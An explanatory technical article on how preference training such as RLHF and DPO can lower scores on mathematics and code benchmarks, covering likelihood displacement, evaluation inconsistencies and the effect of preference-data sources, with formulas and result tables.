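# Why preference training can lower performance on tasks with one correct answer

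## How preference training works and how correct answers are scored

In preference training, developers train a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. This stage normally follows pretraining on a large body of text and further training on example answers. It suits qualities such as helpfulness or tone, which people can recognise more easily than define, and it has become a standard part of building chat assistants.

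Models that go through preference training tend to score higher on tests of chat quality. But in many experiments, the training either lowered the share of correct answers on tasks with one correct answer or raised it by less than simpler training did. These tasks include mathematics problems, programming exercises and questions that demand an exact output format. Most of the published evidence comes from open models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on benchmarks that are now several years old, so the figures do not transfer directly to the most capable systems of 2026. Much of the dispute over the cause is about which probabilities the training changes and which ones a test measures.

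### The probability of a whole response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens already on the page. The probability of a whole response is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write as

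$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_k$ its $k$-th token and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the term in reinforcement learning for a system that chooses actions.

Multiplying several hundred token probabilities gives a tiny number, so researchers work with its natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. If the typical token in a 200-token solution has a probability of about 0.905, each token contributes about −0.1 and the whole response has a log-probability of −20. The model then has about a two in a billion chance of producing exactly that text. Even a good model gives any single wording a low probability, because a correct solution can be worded in so many ways. Training is concerned with the change in log-probability. A rise of 1 multiplies the probability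 by about 2.7, and a rise of 5 multiplies it by about 148.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) acts on this quantity directly. Developers give the model a set of prompts with responses and train it to reproduce the responses token by token. The loss, the number that training is designed to reduce, is $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. It falls only when the given response becomes more probable. The probabilities at each step must add up to one, so raising the probability of the given token lowers the combined probability of the alternatives. However, the training set contains only responses to imitate, so the model gets no examples of wrong answers to avoid.

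### From comparisons to a reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The data are on-policy if the responses come from the model being trained, and off-policy if they come from a different or earlier model. In chat pairs, people or a judge model label the responses for general quality. In correctness pairs, the chosen response reaches the right answer and the rejected one does not.

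To learn from pairs, developers need a rule that connects a verdict to a number. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to infer the strength of sports teams from match results. It gives each response a score, or reward, $r$, and sets the probability that the chosen response $y_w$ beats the rejected response $y_l$ at

$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

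Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the probabilities. The model also assumes that preferences are consistent, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C should usually prefer A to C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that real judgements sometimes form a cycle, with C preferred to A, because different qualities decide different comparisons.

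*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes one application of this rule. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Labellers then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a network of 6 billion parameters that assigns a single number to a prompt and response. Its loss is $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, so training raises the reward of the preferred response, $y_w$, relative to that of the other, $y_l$. Because the loss depends only on the difference between rewards, the researchers could shift all the rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

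Labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the labels were noisy, and they also reflected qualities other than correctness. Free text generation made up 45.6% of the reward model's prompts and brainstorming 11.2%, while closed question answering made up 2.6%. A reward model trained on this mixture gets little training in distinguishing a correct sum from an incorrect one.

In the last step the researchers used reinforcement learning: the model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization made high-scoring responses more likely. The general objective is

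$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that the current model $\pi$ writes. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The divergence is zero when the two models match and grows as they become more different. The penalty limits how far the model can move from its starting point to increase a reward that is only an estimate. The penalty did not protect every ability, so the InstructGPT researchers also mixed pretraining text into this step to repair losses on public language benchmarks.

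### The DPO loss

The full procedure requires a separate reward model and a reinforcement learning run that is hard to keep stable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) offered a way around both. The method, DPO for short, starts from the same objective and solves it on paper. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum over all responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. A little rearranging turns the objective into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The second part does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is largest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy: the reference model with each response weighted up or down according to its reward.

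This formula is useless for direct calculation, because nobody can add up all possible responses to get $Z(x)$. But it can be turned round to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the troublesome term cancels. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ gives the margin

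$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

and the DPO loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$. In words, the margin is how much more the chosen response has gained in log-probability over the reference model than the rejected one has, scaled by beta. Developers can compute it from four log-probabilities and train on it much as they would in SFT.

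Beta determines how far the log-probabilities must move to produce a given margin. At 0.1, the default in *Direct Preference Optimization*, a margin of 1 requires the preferred response's log-probability to rise by 10 relative to the rejected one's. At 0.5, it requires a relative rise of 2. A larger beta therefore lowers the loss with less movement and keeps the model closer to its starting point. The gradient from each pair also shrinks as its margin $m$ grows, in proportion to $\sigma(-m)$. This factor is 0.5 at the start, about 0.27 at a margin of 1 and about 0.05 at a margin of 3. It never reaches zero, so if the same response in a pair is always labeled as preferred, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

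DPO measures each change against a reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of this reference model. The constraint gives only loose protection. Raheja and Pochhi note that it holds only at the optimal solution, not on the way there, and the loss for each pair has no term for anything the model might write other than the two responses.

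Because DPO measures each response against a reference model, its loss can also fall while the trained model still favours the rejected response. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −30 and the rejected one −20, and training moves them to −26 and −21. At a beta of 0.1, the margin rises from 0 to 0.5 and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.47, yet the rejected response is still about 148 times more likely than the chosen one. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue from such cases that DPO rewards an advantage relative to the reference model, which follows from the formula. They also argue that its derivation relies on an unstated assumption that the optimal policy prefers whatever people prefer. This second claim is open to question, since substituting the policy for the reward is valid algebra for any reference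 model that gives both responses some probability. Yang and colleagues also accept that the original objective can favour the rejected response if the reference model favours it strongly enough.

### Two kinds of test

Chat benchmarks score a model by comparing responses, much as preference training does. AlpacaEval 2 uses 805 instructions like those people give a chatbot. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both respond to each instruction, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and a model compared with itself gets 50%.

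A judge can respond to features that have little to do with quality, such as length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model to be concise, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell to 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. They corrected for this with a regression that separates the effect of length from the effects of the model and the instruction's difficulty, then sets the length effect to zero. After the correction, the same two prompts gave win rates of 41.9% and 51.6%. The models that lost the most places in the ranking were open models trained with human feedback, which Dubois and colleagues consider consistent with those models having exploited the judge's bias toward length. Some of the gains from preference training on uncorrected chat benchmarks may therefore come from longer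 answers.

Arena-Hard-Auto is a harder test based on the same principle. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) drew its 500 prompts from 200,000 that users had sent to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two anonymous models. A judge model first writes its own solution, then rates the tested model's answer against a baseline answer on a five-point scale. It rates each pair twice, with the positions swapped, and the Bradley–Terry model converts the ratings into a score. The rankings correlate at 98.6% with those from human votes, so the test is a good proxy for what users prefer. Many of the prompts concern programming or mathematics, and the judge model's ratings determine the score on these too.

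Other benchmarks compare the model's answer with a known correct one. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model must work out how many she sold altogether. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, scores such problems by exact match, so a response that ends in 72 is right and one that ends in 70 gets no credit, however clear its explanation. The working still matters because the model uses its earlier steps when it writes the answer. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to give the answer without any steps, its accuracy dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%. They also warn that flawed reasoning sometimes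 produces the correct number, and the score does not reflect the flaw.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school competitions. The model must put its final answer in a LaTeX box (`\boxed{}`), and a program compares the contents with the reference answer. The program accepts harmless differences, such as extra spaces or 0.5 instead of 1/2, but it needs the box to find the answer.

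Text matching fails for code, since countless different programs do the same job. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore ran the programs. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each, small checks that a function returns the right output for a given input. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes every test. From $n$ attempts of which $c$ pass, the estimate for a problem is

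$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 20 of 200 attempts succeed, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 66%. Passing the tests is good evidence that code is correct, but not proof. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests to HumanEval, pass@1 fell by up to 19.3%.

A verifier is a program that decides whether an answer is right, such as an answer matcher or a set of unit tests. Developers can also use one to supply the reward during training. The tests from 2021 are now dated as measures of the state of the art. The models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of MATH, while *MathNet* (April 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4% on its benchmark of Olympiad-level problems. GSM8K and MATH remain useful for comparing training methods on smaller models.

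### Equal margins, opposite changes

Take a correctness pair for the problem about the clips. The chosen solution ends in 72. The rejected one doubles the April figure where it should halve it, and ends in 144. Under the reference model both have a log-probability of −20. Training with a beta of 0.1 could then end in either of these ways:

| | Start | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen solution | −20 | −25 | −15 |
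| Log-probability of the rejected solution | −20 | −35 | −25 |
| Margin | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Probability of the chosen solution, relative to the start | 1 | 1/148 | 148 |

In case A, the log-probability of the chosen solution has fallen by 5 and that of the rejected one by 15. In case B, the chosen solution has gained 5 and the rejected one has lost 5. The difference is 10 in both cases, so the margin and the preference loss are identical, and the chosen solution is now about 22,000 times more likely than the rejected one. The factor that scales the next training step is also the same, so the preference loss does no more to raise the correct solution's probability in case A than in case B. The SFT loss on the chosen solution, by contrast, would have risen from 20 to 25 in case A and fallen from 20 to 15 in case B.

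These changes are small when spread over 200 tokens. The probability of a typical token in the chosen solution starts at 0.905, then falls to 0.882 in case A and rises to 0.928 in case B. Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for outcomes like case A, where the probability of chosen responses falls while the preference loss improves.

The effect on a test score is less direct. When a model samples its answer, its chance of solving the problem is the combined probability of every response that ends in 72, including the chosen solution. Accuracy in case A falls if the lost probability goes to solutions that end in another number, but not if it goes to other solutions that reach 72.

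## What happens to mathematics and code scores after training on chat preferences

Training on human feedback can make a model less accurate at tasks unrelated to the feedback. Researchers noticed this early and called it an "alignment tax", a phrase that later papers trace to a 2021 report by Amanda Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. A year later, the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, defined the tax as an additional cost of aligning a model and warned that developers might not adopt a technique if the tax was high. The InstructGPT researchers considered their own tax low because mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning step had reversed most of the losses on public benchmarks.

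That remedy acted on absolute probabilities because the researchers trained on the pretraining text with the same kind of loss as in SFT. The standard DPO loss has no such term.

Anthropic's experiments suggested that the effect of preference training on test scores depends on model size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), smaller models did much worse on a wide variety of tests after this training. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on zero-shot tests, where the prompt contains no worked examples, and held steady on few-shot tests, where it contains some. Training on feedback about helpfulness and harmlessness also raised the programming scores of models already fine-tuned on code. The researchers presumed this was because the models had become better at following instructions.

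These early studies mostly measured performance on ordinary language tasks. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), for example, tested a model on common-sense questions and French-to-English translation before and after preference training. Mathematics became the main concern as DPO spread.

### The usual experiment

Researchers who propose a new preference loss usually train an open model of 7 to 9 billion parameters on chat pairs and report its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard. The pairs usually come from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 judged several models' responses to about 61,000 prompts. Some researchers then check whether training lowered scores on the benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. Its six tests include GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects) and ARC (multiple-choice science questions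 from school).

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, ran a large version of this experiment. SimPO is their own variant of DPO, and its loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, so the loss compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses. The constant $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen response should beat the rejected one. The loss uses no reference model, but as in DPO, it depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so likelihood displacement remains possible.

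Meng and colleagues compared nine methods, including DPO and SimPO, in four settings. Two started from the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which they fine-tuned on 200,000 chat conversations and then trained on UltraFeedback. The other two started from the "Instruct" versions, which the developers had already tuned for chat. For these, the model itself wrote five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a small reward model, PairRM, picked the best and the worst, so the data were close to on-policy. Each run made one pass over the pairs.

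All nine methods raised the AlpacaEval 2 score in all four settings, but GSM8K accuracy fell in 29 of the 36 runs. DPO's largest drop was with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 68.7% to 49.8%, or 249 fewer correct answers on a test of 1,319 problems. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, DPO led to only two fewer correct answers. Meng and colleagues found GSM8K the most volatile of the six benchmarks.

On the multiple-choice tests, DPO changed MMLU scores by less than 2 points in every setting and raised ARC scores by 1.8 to 4.3 points. These questions also have one correct answer, so not every task of that kind shows the losses. One difference is that the leaderboard software scores ARC and MMLU by checking which listed option the model assigns the highest probability, whereas GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution and arrive at a number.

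A result in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2024) fits this reading. When a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B was trained on UltraFeedback with the SimPO loss, its GSM8K accuracy dropped from 51.9% to 45.7%. On MathQA, where the model chooses among given answers, its accuracy went from 42.0% to 42.5%.

An average across benchmarks can hide a drop in mathematics scores. When Meng and colleagues trained their fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with DPO, its score on the GSM8K mathematics test fell by 7.7 points. Its mean score across the six benchmarks still rose by 1.2 points, mostly because of a large gain on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

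### How hard the training pushes

The nine methods lowered accuracy by different amounts. Four of them (RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO) include an SFT loss on the chosen response, which is a kind of anchoring term, an addition to the loss that keeps the absolute probability of the chosen response from falling too far. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K accuracy was between 64.6% and 67.4% after training with those four methods, compared with 43.9% to 58.2% for the other five. Meng and colleagues suggest that the SFT loss explains why ORPO kept its accuracy in mathematics.

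Another possible explanation is that the four anchored methods preserved GSM8K accuracy simply by changing the model less. They also gained the least on AlpacaEval 2, finishing between 26.9% and 31.3%, against 33.1% to 44.7% for the others. Meng and colleagues later added an SFT loss to SimPO and kept the rest of the recipe similar. GSM8K accuracy rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, but the AlpacaEval 2 score dropped from 53.7% to 41.4%.

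A loss term that raises the likelihood of the preferred response does not guarantee that mathematics scores will hold up. RRHF has such a term, and it lowered the fine-tuned Mistral-7B's GSM8K score from 28.1% to 4.8%. KTO, which lacks the term and learns from single responses marked good or bad, raised the same model's score to 38.5%. ORPO, which has the term, raised it to 42.2% but lowered the score of each Instruct model by about 4 points.

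The clearest evidence on how training strength affects scores comes from varying the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. After users complained that the released SimPO models had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge, Meng and colleagues retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at three learning rates. They tested the resulting models zero-shot with a different program, ZeroEval, so the scores are not comparable with those above. All figures are percentages.

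| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 0.0000004 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 0.0000005 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 0.000001 | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

The first 18.6 points of chat improvement came with a drop of 1.5 points on GSM8K, which is about the size of the sampling error on a test of this length. The next 9.1 points came with a drop of 19.6. The drop can therefore go from negligible to severe while the model, the loss and the source of the pairs all stay the same. This affects how to read the nine-method comparison, because Meng and colleagues searched for a good learning rate for each method and their main benchmarks were chat benchmarks, so the search probably favoured settings that lowered GSM8K scores.

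A higher learning rate does not always lower mathematics scores. The same team trained Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, another chat-tuned model, on pairs of its own responses. Its GSM8K accuracy began at 87.4% and ended at 88.5% with DPO and between 87.4% and 88.3% with SimPO, depending on the learning rate. The highest rate was again 0.000001, at which Llama had lost about 20 points. The training still raised Gemma's AlpacaEval 2 score from 51.1% to 67.8% with DPO and to 72.4% in the best SimPO run. Meng and colleagues suspect that the two models differ in some underlying way, but they did not identify how. The models differ in their pretraining data and earlier tuning, and they were also trained on different pairs because each model wrote its own responses.

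### Later tests, and an opposite result

Three later papers repeated much of this protocol, each with its own loss. *RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) modified SimPO so that a pair stops influencing the model once the chosen response is far enough ahead of the rejected one. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) changed DPO to give less weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) adjusted beta during training to keep the factor $\sigma(-m)$, which scales each update, from shrinking too far.

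The table shows percentages before and after preference training. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled. "SFT" means a base model fine-tuned on chat conversations.

| Study | Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral-7B SFT | DPO | 8.4 → 15.1 | 28.1 → 21.8 |
| Meng and colleagues | Llama-3-8B SFT | DPO | 6.2 → 18.2 | 46.3 → 38.7 |
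| Meng and colleagues | Llama-3-8B SFT | SimPO | 6.2 → 22.0 | 46.3 → 31.5 |
| Meng and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 26.0 → 40.3 | 68.7 → 49.8 |
| Meng and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B-it | DPO | 51.1 → 67.8 | 87.4 → 88.5 |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | RePO | 24.0 → 46.7 | 68.7 → 66.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | Mistral-7B SFT | DPO | not given → 20.6 | 38.8 → 31.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | not given → 48.2 | 75.7 → 75.4 |
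| Qu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B SFT | DPO | 6.8 → 19.2 | 49.2 → 55.0 |
| Qu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B SFT | SimPO | 6.8 → 19.7 | 49.2 → 52.5 |
| Qu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B SFT | DPO | 8.5 → 17.2 | 82.2 → 84.5 |

The two sets of results for the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B are hard to reconcile. Meng and colleagues and Qu and colleagues both fine-tuned the base model on the same 200,000 conversations and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. Chat scores rose by almost the same amount, 12.0 and 12.4 points, but GSM8K scores fell by 7.7 points in one study and rose by 5.8 in the other. Sampling error on the test could account for only a point or two of this 13.5-point difference.

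The ranking of methods also differed between the studies. ORPO preserved GSM8K scores best of the nine methods in both of Meng and colleagues' SFT settings, but in the newer study it lost 4.9 points on Llama and 14.7 on Qwen. This is weak evidence against the idea that an SFT loss is enough to protect mathematics scores, because ORPO also failed to improve Llama's AlpacaEval 2 score, so the run may just have gone badly.

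Qu and colleagues also tested the released SimPO models on the same benchmarks and reported "highly similar results", but they give no figures, so it is unclear whether those older models showed gains or losses under the newer evaluation. If the models showed gains, the original losses came largely from how Meng and colleagues measured them, but if they still showed losses, the two teams must have trained differently in some way that affects the scores.

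In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (March 2026), Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues reported that DPO on the original UltraFeedback pairs also raised GSM8K accuracy, from 75.8% to 79.7%. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose by only 3.0 points, so the training may have changed the model only slightly, as in the Llama runs at low learning rates, which did little harm. That cannot explain the gains Qu and colleagues reported, because their chat scores rose much more.

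### One model, several scores

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in testing. Three teams started from a Mistral-7B fine-tuned with the same public recipe, Zephyr. Meng and colleagues measured its GSM8K accuracy at 28.1%, Dong and colleagues at 34.7% and Liu and colleagues at 38.8%. The checkpoints were not all identical, but this 10.7-point spread is larger than the loss from DPO in either study that measured it. Those losses were similar, at 6.4 points for Meng and colleagues and 7.0 for Liu and colleagues. Comparing a "before" score from one paper with an "after" score from another therefore reveals very little about the effect of DPO.

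The RePO results have this weakness, since the starting score of 68.7% and every other GSM8K figure except RePO's own 66.5% are identical to those in the SimPO paper. Wu and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a newer set of pairs. The starting score is still 68.7%, but DPO reaches 73.0%, compared with the 54.5% that Meng and colleagues reported. The apparent gain from preference training depends on the starting score. Liu and colleagues measured the same starting model at 75.7%, and against that baseline DPO would have lost 2.7 points and RePO, at 69.4%, more than 6.

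The size of the loss is uncertain even for a single trained model. Meng and colleagues released the Llama-3-8B-Instruct model that they had trained with SimPO at the highest learning rate. On GSM8K, they found a loss of 13.0 points on the leaderboard test, with five worked examples in the prompt, and 21.1 points on their zero-shot test. Liu and colleagues list the same release among their baselines and report a loss of 5.0 points. On MMLU, the leaderboard test shows a loss of 0.5 points and the zero-shot test shows a loss of 6.8.

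This model scored lower on every test, but the size of the drop varied by a factor of four. A loss of reasoning ability should not depend so heavily on how the question is put. Meng and colleagues list a mismatch of chat templates, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, among the possible causes of the drop. Some of the lost points may therefore come from answer-format errors.

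Chat scores are no more reliable, because they can depend on which model judges the answers. Arena-Hard's original judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI has since retired. Qu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rejudge the preference-trained versions of Llama-3-8B SFT released by Meng and colleagues. Under the old judge, DPO had raised the score from 3.3% to 15.9% and SimPO had raised it to 23.4%. Under the new one, the model scored 26.4% before preference training, 16.3% after DPO and 20.1% after SimPO. All eight preference-trained versions scored below the original model. Qu and colleagues caution that scores from the two judges may not be comparable, and their own runs still show gains on AlpacaEval 2. But the trade of mathematics for chat quality, which seemed clear in 2024, looks worse if the chat gains depend on the judge.

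Liu and colleagues found that GSM8K scores fell under both DPO and FocalPO, but they question whether these drops matter. They argue that general benchmarks are somewhat unrelated to the goals of alignment, such as helpfulness and truthfulness. This fairly describes what the preference pairs reward, but it is less convincing as a defence of the result, because a chat assistant that gets more maths problems wrong is less helpful to people who ask it to solve them.

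The downstream tables in the SimPO, RePO, FocalPO and LSC-DPO papers include no programming test such as HumanEval. They also leave out the harder MATH problems, so their evidence about mathematics covers only grade-school word problems. The main result on code is still the improvement that Anthropic reported in 2022, which came from a different training method and from models already specialised in code.

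The tables also give only one score for each combination of model and method, so they don't show how much scores vary between training runs with different random seeds. A change of 2 points could be due to chance in a single run, but chance is unlikely to explain a large and consistent drop, such as the one in Llama-3-8B-Instruct across the methods without an SFT loss.

### Which pairs the model learns from

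Most of these comparisons change several things at once. Dong and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the training data. They kept the SimPO loss and the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, and varied only how they obtained the preference pairs. Training on UltraFeedback lowered GSM8K accuracy from 51.9% to 45.7%, while training on pairs built from the model's own responses raised it. Accuracy reached 54.4% when the model wrote five responses to each prompt and a reward model picked the best and worst, and 54.6% when the model served as its own judge.

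The third source of pairs was SynPO, the paper's own method. The model generates new prompts from random keywords and answers them, and a second copy of the model, trained on 18,000 responses from GPT-4 Turbo, rewrites the answers. The rewritten answer is the chosen response, and an answer from the original model is the rejected one. Over four rounds, GSM8K accuracy stayed between 55.3% and 56.3%.

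Weak training does not explain these gains. SynPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 32.1%, compared with 22.0% for UltraFeedback. The self-judging model reached 24.8%, but the model trained on reward-model pairs reached only 14.2%. The comparison slightly favours the newer data, because the GSM8K figures for the two simpler methods are the best from several rounds of training.

The advantage disappeared with Mistral-7B. SynPO raised GSM8K accuracy from 34.7% to 36.4% in the first round, but accuracy then fell to 27.4% and 25.3% before recovering to 31.1%. Dong and colleagues attribute the drop to the model that filtered the pairs. They had used ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, for Llama, and PairRM, which has 0.4 billion and was presumably worse at catching errors, for Mistral. They did not test this explanation by swapping the two models.

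Meng and colleagues did make that swap, in a different setting. When they ranked the responses of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ArmoRM instead of PairRM, the GSM8K score rose from 49.8% to 54.5% after DPO and from 57.0% to 66.4% after KTO. Better labels evidently help, but DPO still left the model 14 points below its score before preference training. Both reward models rate a response as a whole and have no answer key, so a well-written solution with the wrong total can still be labeled as the preferred response, a mistake that correctness pairs rule out.

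## Whether pairing correct with incorrect solutions removes the problem

When each pair contains a correct and an incorrect solution, a verifier can select the preferred one, so nobody has to judge quality. DPO on such pairs usually raises scores in mathematics and code, but the gains are uneven, and in one experiment a strong mathematics model lost more than two-thirds of its accuracy. This suggests that bad labels are not the only cause of the losses after chat training.

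### Three meanings of "degrades"

Researchers who write that DPO degrades reasoning may mean any of three things:

- The trained model scores below the model it started from.
- It scores below a model trained with SFT on the same problems.
- It scores below a model trained by reinforcement learning with a verifier reward, which the model earns for each answer the verifier accepts.

A benchmark score shows that training has damaged something only if it is lower than the starting model's. If a DPO-trained model merely scores below one trained with SFT or reinforcement learning, DPO was less effective at using the problems than the other method.

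One run can succeed by one of these standards and fail by the others. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K problems using DPO, SFT or a variant of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Accuracy rose from 31.2% to 49.1% with DPO, 54.4% with SFT and 58.0% with the GRPO variant. DPO improved accuracy by 17.9 points but finished 5.3 points behind SFT and 8.9 behind the GRPO variant.

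### A controlled comparison

That result comes from a study of about 240 training runs in a single code base, which avoids many of the software and testing differences that make separate papers hard to compare. All the runs started from the Instruct versions of Qwen 2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts ("self-play") at GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. At 7 billion parameters, Li used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Li trained all the weights of the smaller models in the table. The figures are GSM8K accuracy in percent, counting an answer as correct only if it is in a set format.

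| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO variant | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared loss that targets a fixed margin. By the strict rule, SimPO at 3B is the only entry in the table that scores below its starting model. The ranking of the methods changes considerably with model size. SFT beats every preference method at 1.5B and 3B but comes last at 7B, where SimPO rises from last to first.

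SFT used the reference solutions that come with GSM8K, while DPO used pairs from self-play, so the two methods differed in both data and loss. The difference in data could explain some of the reversal. A model that solves a third of the problems may learn a lot from short reference solutions, but one that already solves three-quarters may learn little from them. Li did not run SFT on the models' own correct solutions, which would have tested this.

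Reinforcement learning's lead at 1.5B also depends on the version of GRPO. Two other versions in the same study reached only 39.6% and 5.2%, the second after its training broke down. The successful version used about ten times as much compute per point gained as SFT.

Li then compared 20 preference losses at 1.5B parameters, with five runs each. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%. Testing 19 alternatives against DPO makes it more likely that at least one will look better by chance, so Li divided the usual 5% threshold by 19 and required a p-value below 0.0026. No alternative beat DPO by that standard, and SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%.

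From this Li concludes that the choice of loss changes the score by about one point and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO. The test is too weak to support that. ORPO averaged 53.9% and DPOP 53.6%, about four points above DPO. Given the spread between runs that Li observed, ORPO would have needed a lead of roughly six points to pass the test. Both losses also discourage a fall in the chosen response's probability. The data are as consistent with a real advantage for these losses as with no advantage. Even so, no variant scored higher than SFT, which reached 54.4% at this size.

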